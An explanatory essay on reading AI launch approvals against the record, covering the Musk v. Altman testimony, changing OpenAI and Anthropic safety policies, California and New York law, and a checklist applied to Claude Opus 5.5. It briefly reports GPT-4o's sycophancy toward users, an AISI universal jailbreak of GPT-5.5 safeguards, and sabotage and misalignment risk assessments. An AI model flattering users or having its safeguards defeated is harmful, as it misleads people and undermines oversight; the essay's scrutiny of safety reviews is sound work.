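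Under cross-examination, Altman denied the broader accusation that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. His legal team described the questioning as "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. Neither reply specifically addresses what he told Murati about the lawyers.

Most of the people involved had something to gain. Musk owns a competing AI company and was asking the court to remove Altman from his job, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati now runs a competitor too. But she testified under oath, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which makes a simple grudge less likely.

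The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's duties as a charity, and the court could reject them without deciding that question. The judge had also warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

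Some versions of the accusation go further than the testimony. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert on non-profit governance testified that a board couldn't accept such conduct, but the Piedmont Exedra made clear that he was assuming Molo's facts. Murati's testimony is about skipping one particular review board. OpenAI may have tested the model in other ways, and even thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, considered the decision to skip the board "not crazy". A company can reasonably exempt a modified model from a full review, but the serious accusation is that Altman invented a lawyer's opinion to justify the exemption.

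Toner said later that the four directors who fired Altman in 2023 "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Directors who can't believe their chief executive can't do their job, but these directors shouldn't have had to rely on Altman's word about approvals.

People heard about all of the disputed approvals second-hand. A reviewer who hears that "legal has cleared it" should check with legal and ask to see a record of the approver's name, the date, the model version and exactly what the approval covers. An exemption needs the same record, since it has the same effect on the launch. Better still, the deployment software can block a release until the approver has signed in and confirmed it, so that word of mouth is not enough to launch a model.

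The Indian case needs one more remedy because two companies had the model. If a partner can run small trials with real users and later argue that they weren't a release, the review comes too late. The companies' agreement should therefore count any public use as a deployment, however small.

### Standards that move

A model can also pass because the company has changed the rule. When OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* reported that the company would deploy its latest technology only if it judged the technology safe in specific areas such as cybersecurity and nuclear threats. Sherwood News later summarised the rule as a promise not to release any model that scored "high" or "critical", but OpenAI now sells models with both ratings.

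That comparison makes the change look bigger than it was. The 2023 limit applied to a model's score with safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with "high" abilities if its safeguards lowered the score enough. The current ratings describe the model's abilities before safeguards, and the SAG then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The new rule still depends more on judgement, because the old one set a fixed limit on the score.

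The clause in the 2025 framework about competitors' unprotected models could move the standard again. It lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to such a model if OpenAI judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's reasoning is sound when the two models are equally useful to an attacker, but that is hard to establish, and OpenAI makes the comparison itself. The condition about staying more protective is meant to prevent a race to the bottom but would only slow it. Suppose one company has almost no safeguards. A second lowers its own to slightly above that level, and a third lowers its own to slightly above the second's. Both stay more protective than a competitor, but the least careful company has set the standard for all three. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

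Anthropic weakened a different commitment, the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, as *Transformer* reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The argument has some merit, because a company that stops training can't study the newest models or use its position to argue for better rules.

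But the old pledge mattered most when competitors were close behind, and the new policy exempts that situation. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing and might do so without a rule. A company with close competitors is much more tempted to go ahead with weak safeguards unless a binding promise stops it. Anthropic did announce the change openly, which is much better than quietly breaking the pledge, so customers could at least take it into account.

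The phrase "meets our safety policy" in a sign-off meant something different in January 2026 than it did in March, so the approval should identify the version of the policy that reviewers used. A policy change made while a model was being tested, or shortly before it was due to cross a threshold, deserves particular suspicion. The company can address that suspicion by applying the rules in force when testing began, or by recording what the old rules would have required and why it departed from them.

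In 2023, OpenAI proposed a more direct remedy. It promised regular safety drills to test itself "against the pressures of our business and our own culture", according to an agency report in the Lokmat Times. A drill could, for example, give reviewers a fictional model with a serious fault, a launch date three days away and an impatient executive, to test whether they would still hold the model back. A reviewer at OpenAI could usefully ask when the last drill took place and what happened.

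### When reviewers have to prove that a launch is unsafe

A standard can also change during a single meeting, without anyone rewriting a rule. The best-known example is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated the decision and published its report that June.

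On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that cold could stop the boosters' rubber seals from containing hot gas. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which they had flight experience. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

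Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, told the commission that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it wasn't safe to launch. In an ordinary flight readiness review, he said, they would have had to prove that it was safe. The incomplete data would have stopped the launch if Thiokol had had to show that the seals would work, but because the burden was reversed, the gaps counted in favour of flying.

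OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o in April 2025 partly fit this pattern. The testers had only a feeling that something was wrong, and the company asked whether that was enough to withhold an update that its measurements supported. It could instead have asked whether those measurements ruled out the problem the testers had sensed. They didn't, because none of the tests measured it.

The comparison fails in important ways. Boisjoly and his colleagues identified a specific part, explained how it might fail and recommended against the launch. OpenAI's testers didn't identify sycophancy, and the company's account doesn't say that any of them asked for a delay. OpenAI could also withdraw its update within days, whereas the Challenger launch couldn't be undone. Less proof of safety is reasonable for a release that a company can undo, as long as the harm in the meantime would be small. The shuttle is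 a closer comparison for published weights, or for a model that could help someone carry out a large attack in an afternoon.

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, either. A seal has one job, but customers use a model for millions of tasks. A rule that demanded complete proof would therefore block every release. Reviewers can reasonably require proof of something narrower, such as that red-teamers can't get working instructions for a biological weapon within a set number of hours. They should write these requirements down before testing starts and agree that an unclear result counts as a failure. Otherwise, anyone with doubts may have to prove them justified just before the launch.

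## How to read a launch announcement against the record

People outside a company can't see whether a review had any of these faults, so they have to work from what the company publishes. Some of those documents commit the company to much more than others. For example, an executive can delete a careless post, but California can penalize a company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk. When two statements about a launch differ, it usually makes sense to rely on the one that would have worse consequences for the company if it were wrong.

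### From a post to a legal report

| Statement | Who stands behind it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| An executive's post | The executive, in a sentence or two | Dates and any specific fact in it |
| A launch article | The company, which is also selling the model | Availability, prices, named testers and some scores |
| A system card | The company, usually through its safety staff | Tests and results for one model, compared with earlier ones |
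| A risk report | The company, sometimes with an outside reviewer | Each step of the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| A report required by law | A legal entity that a regulator or attorney general can pursue | Whether it came out on time and covers what the law lists |

The categories overlap, since a system card can double as the report that California requires.

A launch article can be accurate and still give a better impression of a model than its system card does. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published the same day, includes less flattering results. When tested as a programming and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards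 in customers' versions, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Both documents can be right because they report different tests, but someone who read only the article would have missed these weaker results.

Companies can also edit a system card after launch. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that on 10 February the company changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new wording matched the original promise in an earlier card, so the edit was a correction, but it still narrowed the commitment. On the same day, Anthropic added links to a sabotage risk report it had just published, days after the model went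 on sale. Keeping a dated copy of a card helps readers who rely on it to spot such changes.

In a risk report, a company commits to an argument as well as a set of results, so critics can challenge its reasoning. They can't do that with a post that only announces that the risk is low. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on sabotage as numbered claims, starting with what experience with earlier models would lead one to expect, so a reader can accept one claim and reject another. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

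### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

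The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models or about how the company manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. The ban isn't limited to formal reports, so it should also cover a launch article and probably an executive's post on the company's behalf. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so a wrong forecast based on sensible tests would probably be lawful, but a false claim that staff had run tests would not.

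The ban covers only catastrophic risk, for which the Act sets roughly the same threshold as OpenAI's governance framework (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). If a company falsely claimed that its chatbot doesn't flatter people, only other laws would apply, if any did. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company that makes billions, so the prospect of a public finding that it lied may deter it more.

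The Act requires a company to follow its published framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework says. OpenAI now has two frameworks, so it matters which one the requirement covers. In May 2026, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But it designated the newer Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. OpenAI may therefore be able to break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without violating the Act's requirement, although a misleading statement about having kept the promise could still be unlawful.

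In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI send a Safety and Security Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, which foreseeable conditions would undermine the justification, and how it decided to proceed. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it has already sent an interim one. The public gets at most a summary, so an outsider usually can't check the reasoning.

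The code also expects companies to keep the report up to date. OpenAI promises in its governance framework to update a report if it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by further training, a new integration or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether an update is needed. It won't consider one necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The second exception could matter a lot because OpenAI releases models so often and may keep selling the old model after its successor arrives.

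New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, and dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires officials to approve a model before launch. A company can therefore comply with both laws and still release a dangerous model, as long as it follows its own framework and describes the risk honestly.

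### Late, missing and disputed records

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. When the model reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke argued that it introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and was less intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already documented. That is a fair reason to publish a shorter document but a weaker reason to publish none, since readers had to take the comparison with o3 on trust. OpenAI now documents much smaller releases. By late November 2026, its deployment safety page listed an October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and a separate addendum for Luna.

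Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. The release was on 25 March 2025, and within days people could use the model for free. Google called the release experimental and planned to publish a model card when the model became generally available. The card it published on 16 April was short, and critics complained that it had too little detail to show what Google had tested. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking transparency commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

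The tests may well have been rigorous, but people were using the model for three weeks before they could read about the testing. California's law would make this harder, because it requires the report by the time of deployment. But the law doesn't count it as deployment if a company gives outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, and a company might try to describe a free public "experiment" that way.

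The March 2026 complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro was that OpenAI had released it without separate safety documentation. A Pro version typically uses more computing on each answer, so much of the standard model's system card also applies to it. But extra computing can also help with a dangerous task, and under OpenAI's framework, testers are supposed to use a model's most powerful settings. OpenAI's closest thing to an answer came with the next model, when it tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where it thought the difference from the standard model mattered, according to thezvi in *GPT 5.5*. This seems reasonable if the company also lists the results it carried over from the standard model and explains why they still apply.

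The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. OpenAI released this programming model in February 2026 and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had launched without them. If so, the company had also broken SB 53. OpenAI had said in the system card that it considered the framework's wording ambiguous and believed the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, which it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. The company told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law.

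California's attorney general declined to comment on any investigation at the time. He has since sued OpenAI, but no court appears to have ruled on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. OpenAI may be reading its rules as they were intended. Even so, a company that finds an ambiguity in its rules should settle it before a model is waiting to launch, because by then one reading is much more convenient. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its interpretation, which allowed outsiders to challenge it. A company that disclosed less might have avoided the dispute, so a lack of public complaints is poor evidence that a launch followed the rules.

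### How much an approval should change an estimate

Even a complete and timely record doesn't settle how much an approval shows about a model's safety. That depends on how often models that should be rejected pass the review.

Suppose that 90% of the models a company considers for release meet its safety standard, and that its review passes 99% of those. Let *b* be the share of substandard models that also pass. The probability that an approved model meets the standard is then

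(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × *b*).

All of these numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on *b*.

| Share of substandard models that pass | Probability that an approved model meets the standard | Refusals per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | 99 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 59 |
| 95% | 90.4% | 14 |
| 99% | 90.0% | 10 |

A reader who knew only the 90% figure would be 90% confident in the model before the review. If half of the substandard models pass, approval raises that confidence to about 95%. If only a tenth pass, approval raises it to about 99%. In the last row, the review approves good and bad models at the same rate, so approval leaves confidence at 90%, though the company could still truthfully announce that every model it sells has passed a safety review.

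The probability also depends on the starting figure. If only half of the candidates met the standard, perhaps because a new training method had made models less predictable, a model approved by the review in the second row would have about a 66% chance of meeting it. A company's approvals can therefore become less reliable even if its reviewers and tests stay the same.

Repeated attempts also weaken a review. Suppose each substandard model has a 50% chance of passing, and the company resubmits any model that fails once, without really fixing it. If the second result is independent of the first, 75% of the substandard models pass, and the probability that an approved model meets the standard falls from 94.7% to about 92%. A reader should look for how many attempts a model needed and what changed between them.

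Outsiders rarely know any of these rates, and counting refusals tells them little. The better reviews in the table lead to more refusals, but a company with 20 candidates a year would expect about two in the first row and one in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. Most refusals are probably never made public either. OpenAI announced that it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't count a bad checkpoint that staff abandon without an announcement.

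The company can test its reviewers more easily than readers can. It could give them some models with deliberately planted faults, without telling them which, and record how many of the faulty ones they approve. This would only measure how well they catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but readers would learn more from a published result than from an assurance that the process is rigorous.

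### A checking procedure

Without those rates, a reader can at least find out what a particular approval covered. The questions below are in order, because each answer depends on the earlier ones.

1. **Which version?** Find the exact name, date and settings of the released model, and check whether the company tested the same version.
2. **Which risks?** List the dangers the company assessed, then look for any that are missing.
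3. **Which threshold?** Look up the wording in the policy that applied at the time, and compare it with what the company claims.
4. **Which safeguards?** Find out which were on during each test, which ones customers get, and whether anybody tested the final combination.
5. **Who decided?** Look for a person or body with the authority to refuse, and for any sign that the advisers disagreed.
6. **Who outside tested it?** Read the tester's own account for the scope, the time allowed and who could edit the text.
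7. **What residual risk did the company accept?** Look for a level of risk and the reasons for accepting it.
8. **What would reverse the decision?** Look for a specific event, such as an unfixed jailbreak, that would make the company restrict or withdraw the model.

Each answer gets one of three marks. "Stated" means the company has published it. "Independently confirmed" means somebody outside the company has checked it and published the result. A news report that repeats the company's claim doesn't count. "Absent" means the documents being checked don't include it.

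GPT-5.5 shows why the fourth question has to cover the final combination of safeguards. After six hours of expert red-teaming, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that worked against OpenAI's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI couldn't properly test that version. A reader who knew only that AISI had tested the safeguards would have given the wrong mark, because AISI did not confirm that the released safeguards work.

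### Claude Opus 5.5, line by line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The marks below cover only the launch article's opening summary and the risk findings in the card's executive summary, where many readers stop. An item marked absent may still appear later in the card or in the company's August Risk Report, so anyone with a decision to make should check both before concluding that Anthropic never disclosed it.

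The card uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones.

| Question | Mark | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Stated in part | The name and date; no confirmation that the tested and released checkpoints match |
| Which risks? | Stated | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misalignment and cyberattacks |
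| Which threshold? | Stated, except for cyber | CB-1 but not CB-2; no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI; for cyber, a comparison with earlier models |
| Which safeguards? | Stated | The biological safeguards of Fable 5.1; cyber safeguards with a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks |
| Who decided? | Absent | No person or body named |
| Who outside tested it? | Independently confirmed for METR, stated for Frontier Design | Both tested the model before release |
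| What residual risk? | Stated for misalignment, absent for the rest | "Low" risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment |
| What would reverse the decision? | Absent | No trigger for restricting or withdrawing the model |

The model version tested varies. For some of the agent tests, Anthropic removed the additional safeguards it applies for customers. For a simulated influence campaign, it used a variant with less safety training. These tests didn't measure the product that customers get.

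The safeguards are easy to misread in press reports. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reported that the model has the same protective measures as Fable 5.1. According to the card, the cyber safeguards are about as hard to defeat as those on Fable 5.1, but they enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, which launched with fairly relaxed restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that in practice, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8.

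Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is weaker than saying none exists. It also plans to narrow the wider safety margin once its filters block fewer harmless requests, so a reader who relies on that margin should check again in a few months.

METR's test is the best-confirmed item in the table, but it was narrow. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and mainly tested it on five difficult tasks to judge how much it might speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessing the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

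In the card, Anthropic wrote that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination" about AI research. That is compatible with METR's summary, but a hurried reader could think METR had confirmed the threshold finding. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, attributed the claim of outside testing to Anthropic, so the press coverage isn't independent confirmation.

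The biological finding depends on a threshold that Anthropic had recently reworded. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 hadn't reached CB-2 partly because the model's failures limit how far it can "substitute for scarce human expertise". According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the earlier threshold was whether a model could significantly help people trying to make a new weapon, which is easier for a model to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. Opus 5.5 may be below both versions of the threshold, but the summary only shows that Anthropic considers it below the newer one.

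The rating for misalignment had changed too. Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" that the risk is low, which was true, but the company had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Comparing a card with the previous one is often the quickest way to find what has got worse.

### What changed in November

The finding on AI research needed re-examining within seven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier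 rate.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as a company observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speed-up plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in its S-1, the registration document it filed before selling shares to the public, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over material errors in an S-1, so this admission deserves more weight than a line in a launch article.

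None of this shows that the September card was false. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and METR's range includes values on both sides of 2. The evidence may also have changed between September and October. But the card's summary covers what Anthropic's measures had shown, while the threshold, in Cotra's account, also covers what the company expects. A reader who compared the two wordings in September could reasonably have asked Anthropic what speed-up it expected.

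There was already some reason for doubt about the summer's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. The review confirms Anthropic's view of the risk from models that predate Opus 5.5, so it doesn't change the table's mark for residual risk.

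Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes checking harder, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his post. Both reasons are plausible, though the first would also apply to details that were merely embarrassing. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy. If Anthropic concludes there that it has crossed the threshold, readers should check whether it dates the crossing before or after 22 September.
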